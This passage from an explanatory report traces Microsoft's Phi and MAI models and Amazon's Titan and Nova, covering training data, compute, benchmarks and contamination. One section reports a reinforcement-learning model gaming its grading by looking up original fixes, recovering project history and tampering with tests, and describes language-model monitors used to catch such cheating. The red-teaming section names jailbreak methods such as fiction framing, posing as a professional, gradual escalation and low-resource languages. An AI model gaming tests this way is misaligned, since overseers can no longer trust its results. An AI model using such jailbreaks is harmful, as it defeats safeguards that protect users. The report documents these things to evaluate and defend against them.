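The results were good, but the improvement was not in proportion to the increase in size. When the models saw a few worked examples first, Megatron-Turing scored 87.2% against GPT-3's 86.4% at guessing the last word of a passage, and 82.4% against 79.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its lead was larger on yes-or-no questions about a text, where it scored 84.8% against 77.5%. On harder reading questions from English exams, it scored 47.9%, far behind the 71.6% of DeepMind's Gopher, although the two teams used different prompts.

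A likely reason is that the model was trained on too little data, about half a token per parameter. Microsoft trained phi-4 three years later on 700 tokens per parameter. Microsoft did not follow Megatron-Turing with a larger research model. It relied on OpenAI for models of that class, and its own large models now come from Microsoft AI, a separate division. Nvidia continued to build models.

### Phi-1 and textbook data

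The second line began with a suspicion that most training data is poor material to learn from. For *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sampled public code and found files that made no sense without other files, files that only set options, and useful logic buried in undocumented functions. They argued that a model, like a student, would learn more from text that was clear, self-contained and balanced.

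Their model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote only Python. Its training data came in three parts:

- About 6 billion tokens of public code. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner, and a simpler program learned from those ratings to filter a collection of 35 billion tokens.
- Just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5.
- About 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5.

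A language model asked to write thousands of textbooks tends to write the same one over and over. To get variety, the researchers specified a different topic and audience for each textbook and different function names for the exercises.

Phi-1 trained for four days on eight A100 chips, going through the filtered code and textbooks about eight times, or about 51 billion tokens. It then trained on the exercises for another seven hours. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model completes a Python function from a description. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6%. GPT-3.5, which had written much of phi-1's training data, solved 47%, and GPT-4 67%.

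The researchers trained versions with 350 million parameters on different mixtures of data to find out which part mattered. With unfiltered code, the score stopped improving at 12.2%, even after about 200 billion tokens. Filtering the code raised it to 17.7% with less than half as much training, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20.1%. The exercises made by far the largest difference, raising the small version's score to 45% and the full-sized one's from 29% to 51%.

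The comparison supports careful filtering and suggests that the textbooks in the paper's title account for a fairly small part of the improvement. The exercises were short Python functions to complete from a description, the same task used in HumanEval. The similarity helped phi-1 a great deal, but also made people suspicious of its score.

### From phi-1.5 to Phi-4-reasoning

*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, from September 2023, extended the approach beyond code. It introduced phi-1.5, which had the same design as phi-1. The model's training data included about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic textbooks on common sense and general knowledge, generated from 20,000 selected topics. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, followed later that year.

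Phi-3, released in April 2024, used far more training data than its predecessors. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and two larger versions, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, each trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training had two phases. The first used mostly filtered web pages to teach language and general knowledge. The second combined a more heavily filtered subset of those pages with synthetic data meant to teach reasoning. The team left out facts such as the result of a particular day's Premier League match so that more of a small model's limited capacity could go to reasoning.

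On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, phi-3-mini scored 68.8%, close to GPT-3.5's 71.4%. Compressed to about 1.8 GB, it ran on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection. Leaving out facts hurt its performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 64.0% against GPT-3.5's 85.8%.

The phi-3 team plotted MMLU errors against model size for the Phi models and Meta's Llama 2 family, and the Phi models made fewer errors for their size. This is weaker evidence for the effect of data quality than phi-1's ablation, because the two families also differed in other ways. The team acknowledged that going from 3.8 to 7 billion parameters added about seven points on MMLU, but doubling again to 14 billion added only about two. It suspected that its data mixture did not yet suit the larger model.

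Phi-4, released in December 2024, kept the 14 billion parameters and nearly the same design but was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens, with synthetic data used throughout pre-training. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes workflows in which several AI agents wrote and revised the synthetic data, and reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips. It rates Phi-4 as comparable to models with 70 billion parameters.

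In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) conceded that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4. They reported that phi-4 substantially surpassed GPT-4 at answering questions in science, technology and mathematics, and took this as evidence that their methods went beyond distillation. The inference is reasonable, because a model that only imitates another should not surpass it. But the result does not show how much of the gain came from better synthetic data, from post-training, or from training on twice as many tokens as phi-3.

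Microsoft returned to distillation with Phi-4-reasoning, released in the spring of 2025. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4-Reasoning Small Language Models to Rival OpenAI’s o3-Mini* reports that Microsoft trained this 14-billion-parameter model on selected reasoning demonstrations from OpenAI's o3-mini, and that the most capable of the three models released that day matched o3-mini on at least one benchmark. McKay's *Microsoft’s Phi-4 Reasoning Models Push the Limits of Small AI* reports that Phi-4-reasoning outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These comparisons show how much a small model can gain from a good teacher model, but they don't show that Microsoft could have trained the teacher itself.

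### Did the models learn the tests?

Many researchers suspected that Phi's benchmark scores overstated the models' ability. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, had been public since 2021, so copies or close imitations could have ended up in any model's training data. The researchers, who worked at the data company Scale AI, paid people to write a new set in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and kept it private.

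A lower score on the new problems would mean little if those problems were harder, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those of the old problems. They also discarded any problem on which a second solver got a different answer, and ended up with 1,205 of the original 2,108. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

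Some newer models scored lower on the new problems than on the public ones, by up to about 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families did so at almost every size and release, with Phi-2 dropping 6 points. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dropped little or not at all. Phi-2 had still learned real arithmetic, though less than its public score suggested, since it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

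Leaked test questions explain part of the drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k text, a sign that it might have been in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggested other causes, including training data that resembles the benchmark and developers choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. The first would fit Phi's synthetic exercises well, though the study did not test it.

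The Phi researchers' most detailed evidence on contamination is from 2023 and concerns phi-1 and code, so it addresses the GSM1k result only indirectly. Gunasekar and colleagues first searched the exercises for long strings of words shared with HumanEval and found four matches, all false alarms. They then went further than most developers do by deleting every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem in meaning or structure, up to 354,000 of about 880,000, and retraining the model. The retrained model still solved 45.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder with a better prompt.

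This rules out simple copying as the main explanation for phi-1's score. But on the HumanEval problems with no close match among the original exercises, the retrained models and StarCoder scored within two or three problems of each other, and StarCoder was ahead under the strictest filter. The researchers also had colleagues write 50 unusual new problems and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. They described phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but their table shows 52% for phi-1 and 51% for StarCoder, compared with a 17-point gap on HumanEval.

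Phi-1 was about a twelfth of StarCoder's size, so matching its performance was still impressive. The two studies suggest that Phi's training recipe worked, but that its benchmark scores overstated how well because the synthetic data was unusually close to what the benchmarks tested.

### Phi in 2026, and why it stayed small

Sébastien Bubeck, one of the leaders of the Phi work, left for OpenAI in October 2024. Microsoft Research has continued the line with more specialized models. Neowin covered Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, a 2025 model for mathematics and logic on personal devices, and Mu, a separate small model that runs an agent in the Windows 11 settings menu. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which handles images and text, followed in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft trained it on about 200 billion tokens of images and text, a fifth as much as its competitors used. The family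 was still numbered Phi-4 fifteen months after the original phi-4, and Windows Report's *Microsoft’s New Phi-4 Vision 15B Model Decides When to Activate Deep Reasoning* noted that the family often gets less attention than open-weights models such as China's Qwen.

The idea of textbook data has spread further than the Phi models, and researchers are still trying to improve it. *Beyond Rephrasing*, a paper from July 2026, reports better results from synthetic textbooks organized as whole books, for use in a stage between pre-training and post-training.

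Small models are not necessarily cheap to train. The estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives these figures for the two lines:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen in pre-training | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing-NLG (2020) | 17 billion | 157 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| phi-1 (2023) | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
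| phi-3-mini (2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| phi-4 (2024) | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ |

Training phi-4 took about as much computing as training Megatron-Turing, but phi-4 has one thirty-eighth of the parameters, so it needs less computing each time someone uses it. Its training compute was still only about a twelfth of the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and Microsoft did not publish a much larger model trained the same way.

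A larger Phi model probably would not have reached the frontier. The training recipe had brought smaller gains at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and it saved capacity by leaving out facts that users expect a general assistant to know. It also depended on stronger models, nearly all of them from OpenAI, to rate, write or demonstrate the training material. Phi-4 outperformed its teacher model in some technical subjects, but a developer trying to build the world's most capable model has no stronger general model to learn from.

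Microsoft also had little commercial reason to try, since it could already put OpenAI's models into its products. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing AGI independently. In 2026, the Phi researchers described their aim as helping others build smaller, efficient models. Microsoft's flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, came from the company's AI Superintelligence team, as Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported. That team had chosen not to use synthetic data in pre-training.

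## Microsoft AI and how it trains the MAI models

Microsoft formed Microsoft AI, the division that trains the MAI models, in March 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of Inflection AI, and most of the startup's 70 or so employees. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before, some of it from Microsoft, and had built its own large language models and a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft did not buy the company, but press reports say it paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection used the money to compensate its investors, then turned to selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive.

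In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because the team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to enough of a business for merger law to apply. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The ruling on jurisdiction may be more important in the long run, since it means that a company can't escape review in the UK simply by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying its shares.

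Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, became chief executive of Microsoft AI. At first his job covered both models and consumer products such as Copilot and Bing. According to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*, one early model was a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft had post-trained. MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, was the first large model the division trained from start to finish. The technical note *MAI-1* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model entered in 13th place in the text ranking of LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

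### The superintelligence team and its aim

In November 2025, days after the renegotiated OpenAI contract freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Suleyman described a more limited goal, "humanist superintelligence," meaning very capable systems that work for people, stay within limits they set, and focus on problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* describes this goal as "advanced AI capabilities designed to serve people and organizations, not replace them."

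It is hard to say what would count as failing at this goal. Almost any lab would agree that AI should serve people, and the team's first major model is a general-purpose model built for mathematics and programming, using methods much like those of its competitors. Like other labs, the team also expects more computing power to make models more capable. In Microsoft AI's June 2026 keynote transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the speaker calls intelligence "a function of compute" and predicts that the computing power behind frontier models will grow another thousandfold in the next few years.

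Suleyman still heads Microsoft AI, but in March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot, leaving Suleyman to concentrate on models. Parikh's CoreAI group, which builds tools for developers, and Microsoft Research are separate from Microsoft AI.

The team's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was one of seven models Microsoft announced in June 2026. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* pointed out that five of the seven were updates of existing models. MAI-Thinking-1 was new, and Microsoft published an unusually detailed account of how it was made.

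### Thirty trillion tokens written by people

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* begins with MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts foundation model with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for any one token. Half of its layers contain 512 experts each, and the router sends each token to eight of them.

Microsoft AI pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of text and code, none of which a language model had written. It also tried to detect and remove AI-generated text from the web pages it collected. Microsoft's Phi models, by contrast, relied heavily on model-written text. The team argues that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" because a model that imitates another can improve faster at first but is less robust and harder to steer in the long reinforcement learning that follows. Business customers also worry about where training data came from,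 which gives Microsoft a commercial reason to avoid model-written text.

More than half of the training tokens were code:

| Source | Tokens used (trillions) | Share | Average passes through the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 16.4 | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| General web text | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
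| Books and journals | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Good mathematical text was scarce, so the model trained on it about five times, while nearly half of the available web text went unused. Two shorter phases, known as mid-training, added 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection, with more weight on science and mathematics. These phases also trained the model to handle inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* compares an input of that length to a 600-page document.

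Microsoft calls this data "clean" and "appropriately licensed," but the technical report describes a mix of licensed and publicly available material. Its web crawler follows the instructions site owners post for crawlers, which is different from having their permission. Microsoft keeps the full list of datasets and suppliers secret, and the model card leaves its "public data summary" field blank. The card also gives July 2025 as the training cut-off, while the technical report lists books and journals up to March 2026.

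### The ladder of test models

A full training run is too expensive to repeat for every new idea, so Microsoft AI tests changes on a "ladder" of smaller models that share one basic design and have from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. Within an experiment, each model is trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, because otherwise the effect of extra training could be mistaken for the effect of a design change.

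The team judges these models by their loss on text they were not trained on. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. Measuring loss takes little compute, and it works on models too small to do well on a multiple-choice exam. Microsoft AI measures it on nearly 40 private tests and combines the results into one number, in which coding counts for half.

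Loss alone doesn't show whether a change is worth making, since a drop of 0.02 could be trivial or very valuable. The team converts it into computing power, in two steps. It first trains the existing design, the baseline, at several sizes and fits a curve to the results:

L = f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the cost of training. A sets the overall scale, α determines how quickly the loss falls as spending rises, and E is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The team then trains a model with the proposed change, at cost C′, and measures its loss, L′. The efficiency gain (EG) is the cost at which the baseline would reach that same loss, divided by what the new model cost:

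EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′, where f⁻¹(L′) = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α)

Take invented values of A = 1, E = 1 and α = 0.1. At a cost of 1, the baseline has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose the new design, also at a cost of 1, reaches 1.974. Then

EG = (1 / 0.974)¹⁰ ≈ 1.30.

The loss fell by only 1.3%, but the baseline would need 30% more computing to match it. Improvements this small are worth pursuing because loss falls slowly as computing increases.

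Whether a design is more efficient can depend on how efficiency is measured. MAI-Base-1 has experts in every second layer, whereas many developers put them in every layer. Microsoft AI tested the more common design with one extra expert that handles every token. The efficiency gain was 1.03 in arithmetic operations, a slight improvement, but 0.82 in training time on Microsoft's own machines, which was clearly worse, so the team kept the alternating layers.

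Results on small models can also mislead. For an earlier generation, the team prepared two mixtures of training data, one heavy in code and one heavy in science. With small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on science tests, as expected. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. Partway through, the code-heavy model overtook the science-heavy one on the same tests. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Small models may have kept learning from this text, while large ones soon had little left to learn from it. Since then, the team has checked how each mixture's results change with scale, as well as which mixture is ahead.

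### Three specialists and a final model

MAI-Base-1 could predict text but had never seen an example of step-by-step reasoning from an AI model. Microsoft AI taught it to reason by reinforcement learning, using a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced. For a mathematics problem, one round works roughly like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers. If almost all are wrong, or more than 80% are right, the system drops the problem, because there is little to learn from it.
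2. Otherwise the model writes a full set of 128 answers, and a grader gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The system works out how far each reward lies from the average, in standard deviations. If 32 of the 128 answers are right, the average is 0.25, and each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

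Training of this kind tends to break down over thousands of steps. A model may settle on one way of answering and stop exploring, or become so random that it stops working. Microsoft AI added a control that tracks the randomness of the model's choices. When randomness drops too low, the control loosens the limit on how fast training can raise the probability of unusual tokens, and when randomness rises too high, it tightens that limit. If a run collapsed anyway, the team collected about a million of the model's successful solutions, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them and continued from there. This is a form of distillation with Microsoft's own model as the teacher.

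The team trained three specialist models from MAI-Base-1 in parallel. It trained the first on more than 5 million problems in science, mathematics and competitive programming, which it had extracted from textbooks, academic papers and other sources.

The second learned to use tools and repair software. Its training problems came from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to one another's code. Microsoft AI started with 102 million proposed changes and selected 4.87 million that addressed a documented problem. It then tried to rebuild each project as it stood before the repair, so that the model could attempt the repair and automatic tests could grade it. Only 265,617 passed all the checks. The team turned some of the failures into synthetic problems and generated another 130,000 synthetic tasks for tool use, so the ban on synthetic data applied only to pre-training and mid-training.

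The second specialist also found ways to cheat. It could look up the original repair online, recover it from the project's stored history, or tamper with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. It still uses language models to watch for new ways of cheating, since a model can interfere with the testing software without changing the test files.

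Microsoft AI trained the third specialist to be helpful and safe, for which rewards were harder to define. It trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, but found that people's preferences were a poor guide to safety. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft's safety policies still got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. Microsoft AI therefore gives an unsafe answer the lowest possible reward whatever its other merits, because a simple average of quality and safety could reward a well-written but dangerous answer. On factual questions, it penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily and neither rewards nor penalizes admitting ignorance.

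Microsoft AI merged the specialist models into a single model, MAI-Thinking-1, by training it on examples of their work rather than averaging their parameters. About 56% of the examples came from science and programming, 33% from helpfulness and safety, and 11% from tool use. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved the model's safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals.

### Below the legal thresholds, probably

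Pre-training and mid-training together used 33.55 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate of training compute is

6 × (3.47 × 10¹⁰) × (3.355 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware figures support the formula's estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Microsoft AI lost 51 hours of the pre-training run to failures and slowdowns, which it puts at 10% of the total, so the run took about three weeks. Over that time, its 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips ran at about 20% of their theoretical speed, which comes to roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training alone.

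The estimate is 70% of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and 7% of California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for a frontier model under SB 53. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which both laws count. The largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 chips. At the same 20% efficiency, it would take about two weeks to add the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to reach the EU threshold. Generating answers is usually less efficient than pre-training, so the actual time would be longer, and Microsoft has not said how long its runs took. MAI-Thinking-1 was certainly far below California's threshold, but it may have crossed the EU's.

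### How good MAI-Thinking-1 is

Microsoft AI compared the finished model with Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more expensive Opus 4.6, and several others. It took most of the rivals' scores below from their developers' publications. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | — |
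| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | — |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software tasks | 52.8 | — | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working in a command line | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

Microsoft has promoted the model's SWE-Bench Pro score more than any other, because it nearly matches that of Opus 4.6. In October, Microsoft AI (2026) was still advertising "top SWE-Bench Pro results". But all five rivals with a score in the technical report did better, including three open-weight Chinese models that scored between 55.4% and 58.6%.

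The model's clearest weakness is its performance on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI explains that the model had only two tools during its software training and never practiced in a command-line environment like the one in the test. That explanation is reasonable, but the team also ran the test without the benchmark's time limits, which should have raised the score. The weakness matters because a coding agent spends much of its time in a command line.

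In Microsoft AI's own broader tests, MAI-Thinking-1 was close to Sonnet 4.6 overall. It scored much higher on one benchmark of following precise instructions (69% to 50%) and somewhat lower on medical knowledge and very long documents.

The company also paid people to compare answers to 1,276 English-language requests. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%, with the rest tied. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43% and lost 52%. Its lead over Sonnet is barely larger than the margin of error and came from shorter answers and better style. The raters found no clear difference in accuracy or completeness. Some of the requests came from Copilot users, and Microsoft had also used Copilot conversations to train the model's style, so the comparison may have slightly favored MAI-Thinking-1. The comparison also left out requests that needed a coding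 environment or other outside tools.

MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore a competent mid-range model, not a frontier model. That was a good result for a first reasoning model trained without a stronger teacher. It showed that Microsoft could carry out the whole process itself, which the Phi models had not shown. At launch, customers had to apply for access to a private preview.

### Red teaming and the missing tests

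Microsoft AI ran 15 rounds of internal red teaming while it developed the model. Testers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, each with a forbidden goal that they had five to ten conversational turns to reach. The most successful methods were familiar, such as presenting a request as fiction, posing as a professional, or starting with something harmless and escalating gradually. The team turned successful attacks into training data. In the priority categories, the success rate of attacks fell by about 22% in relative terms between the early versions and the final one, so attacks still succeeded more than three-quarters as often. The relative drop was larger for jailbreaks (44%) and hate and fairness (43%) than for mental health (20%).

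In a separate automated test of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, simple attacks succeeded against Microsoft's model 4.4% of the time, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time. The adaptive rate was 25.1% for Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for GPT-5.4, so Microsoft's model was about as resistant as its competitors, though none of the three was very resistant to adaptive attacks.

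Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside contractors also tested the model. They found that it answered some requests in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer or Malay that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages and closed much of the gap, but acknowledged that other less common languages remain a problem.

The internal red teaming did not cover tool use, which is surprising for a model that Microsoft sells for agentic coding. A model that can run commands can do harm that a chatbot can't, such as deleting files or obeying instructions hidden in a web page.

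Microsoft AI also put structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release." Unlike red teaming, such tests measure how much help a model could give if it did not refuse, which matters whenever a jailbreak succeeds. MAI-Thinking-1 was no stronger overall than models already on sale, which supports the argument that it probably added little risk. But that comparison rests on tests of mathematics, programming and conversation, and a model that is average overall can still be unusually good at one dangerous thing, which structured tests are meant to detect. The argument also gets weaker as Microsoft's models catch up with the frontier.

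### MAI-Base-2 and the comparison with OpenAI

In October 2026 Microsoft AI announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger foundation model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. The run took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If the chips worked at the same 20% of their theoretical speed as before, that is

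16,000 × (5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × (3.28 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly four times the estimate for MAI-Base-1. Even at half that efficiency, MAI-Base-2 would be above the EU threshold. It is probably still well below California's.

Suleyman told a staff meeting on the day of the announcement that the new model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 that draws on Business Insider, reports that Microsoft made the comparison in private, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models. Because the comparison relied on that information, few other companies could have made it, and outsiders can't repeat it.

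Suleyman added that the model needed only a twelfth of the computing of a DeepSeek model, which he did not name. Taken literally, that would mean DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the estimate for its V3 model. He more likely meant that the model needed less computing to reach a given loss.

In November, Microsoft compared its model with OpenAI's more openly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all AI developers report how well their foundation models predict text, as a basis for shared safety limits. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average loss on a fixed set of text, so lower is better. Suleyman replied the same day. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. GPT-3.5 had scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91,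 and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. Suleyman described his model as "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more cautious claim than the one he had made to his staff.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, explains two limits of log-perplexity as a measure. First, developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. Tokenization may be less of a problem here, because MAI-Base-1 used a tokenizer from OpenAI, and MAI-Base-2 may do so too. The second and more serious limit is that log-perplexity covers only pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training. Microsoft's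 score is therefore good evidence that it can now pre-train at close to OpenAI's level, at least as of GPT-5.6, but very weak evidence of how good a finished product it could make from the model.

### The November releases

The seven models that Microsoft AI released on November 17 were mostly specialized and cheap. Microsoft AI reported that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. These figures imply that Opus costs eight times as much as Sol, so the result depends heavily on how Microsoft measured price. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, warned that the 5% figure leaves out a lot and pointed to a "cliff" in the model's results on another benchmark, SWE-Atlas. A smaller version, MAI Code 2 Flash, competes with the cheapest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

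Microsoft's boldest claim was that its security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. The model's predecessor had succeeded in July partly by relying on OpenAI. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* explained that this earlier, small model handled up to 90% of the tasks, and Microsoft's software passed the hardest ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

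Security models also make the lack of tests for dangerous capabilities more important, because a model that finds software weaknesses for defenders can find them for attackers too. A low cost per task helps both groups.

None of the November models that Microsoft AI described was a successor to MAI-Thinking-1, which remained the reasoning model in its catalog. Microsoft has a foundation model that may be close to OpenAI's, but it has not yet released a general reasoning model that shows how capable that foundation model can become with post-training.

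## Amazon's own models, from Titan and Nova to Ergo

Amazon was training large language models for Alexa, its voice assistant, before it had a cloud service for selling them. In 2022 its Alexa researchers described text-understanding models with up to 9.3 billion parameters. Models of that size were too slow and expensive for a speaker that has to answer immediately, so the team distilled them into versions with 17 million to 170 million parameters. Later that year Amazon introduced AlexaTM 20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that could summarize or translate after seeing one worked example. Amazon reported that AlexaTM 20B beat Google's PaLM, which was 27 times larger, at summarizing from a single example.

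ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and people began to expect open-ended conversation, which Alexa could not offer. Amazon demonstrated a new Alexa in September 2023 but did not launch it until early 2025, under the name Alexa+. By then it ran partly on Anthropic's Claude.

### Titan

Amazon announced Titan, the first model family it sold to other companies, together with Bedrock in April 2023. The family included models that write text and a model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Amazon later added an image generator.

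Amazon did not publish the sizes of the Titan models it sold. But James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, described one training run in a January 2024 talk. The model had 200 billion parameters, all of them active, and Amazon trained it on 4 trillion tokens with 13,760 Nvidia A100 chips over 48 days. By the usual formula, that is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about two-thirds of the estimate for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, which came more than two years later. Titan's text models were nevertheless never serious rivals to GPT-4 or Claude, so a shortage of computing power can't be the whole explanation. The way Amazon spent it may be part of the answer. Titan got 20 tokens of training data per parameter, while MAI-Base-1 got nearly a thousand per active parameter, which makes for a much cheaper model to run at a similar training cost.

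### The AGI organization and its hired leaders

In mid-2023 Jassy put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge of a new AGI organization that brought together researchers from Alexa and other parts of the company. Prasad reported directly to Jassy. That November, Reuters reported that the group was training a 2-trillion-parameter model code-named Olympus, but Amazon never released a model under that name.

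Amazon then hired leaders from two startups. In June 2024 it recruited David Luan and other founders of Adept, which was building agents that operate ordinary software, and licensed Adept's technology. In August it recruited Pieter Abbeel, two other founders and some of the staff of Covariant, which made AI models for warehouse robots, and took a non-exclusive licence to those models. Amazon did not buy Covariant, though Constantin (2026) calls the deal an acquisition in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*. Microsoft had made much the same kind of deal with Inflection a few months earlier.

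In December 2024 Amazon opened an AGI lab in San Francisco, led by Luan, to work on agents. Prasad's wider organization continued to build general models, which it had just begun to sell under a new name, Nova.

### Nova, Nova Premier and Nova 2

Amazon announced Nova that same month. Micro handled only text, while Lite and Pro also took images and video. Canvas generated images and Reel generated short videos. Amazon again kept the number of parameters secret. Nova Pro's main attraction was its price, about a third of GPT-4o's per token. It scored 85.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, a little below the 88.7% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o.

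Amazon also said little about what it had trained the models on. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing its main sources of licensed data. Amazon had named its agreement with the New York Times but had not made clear whether it had others.

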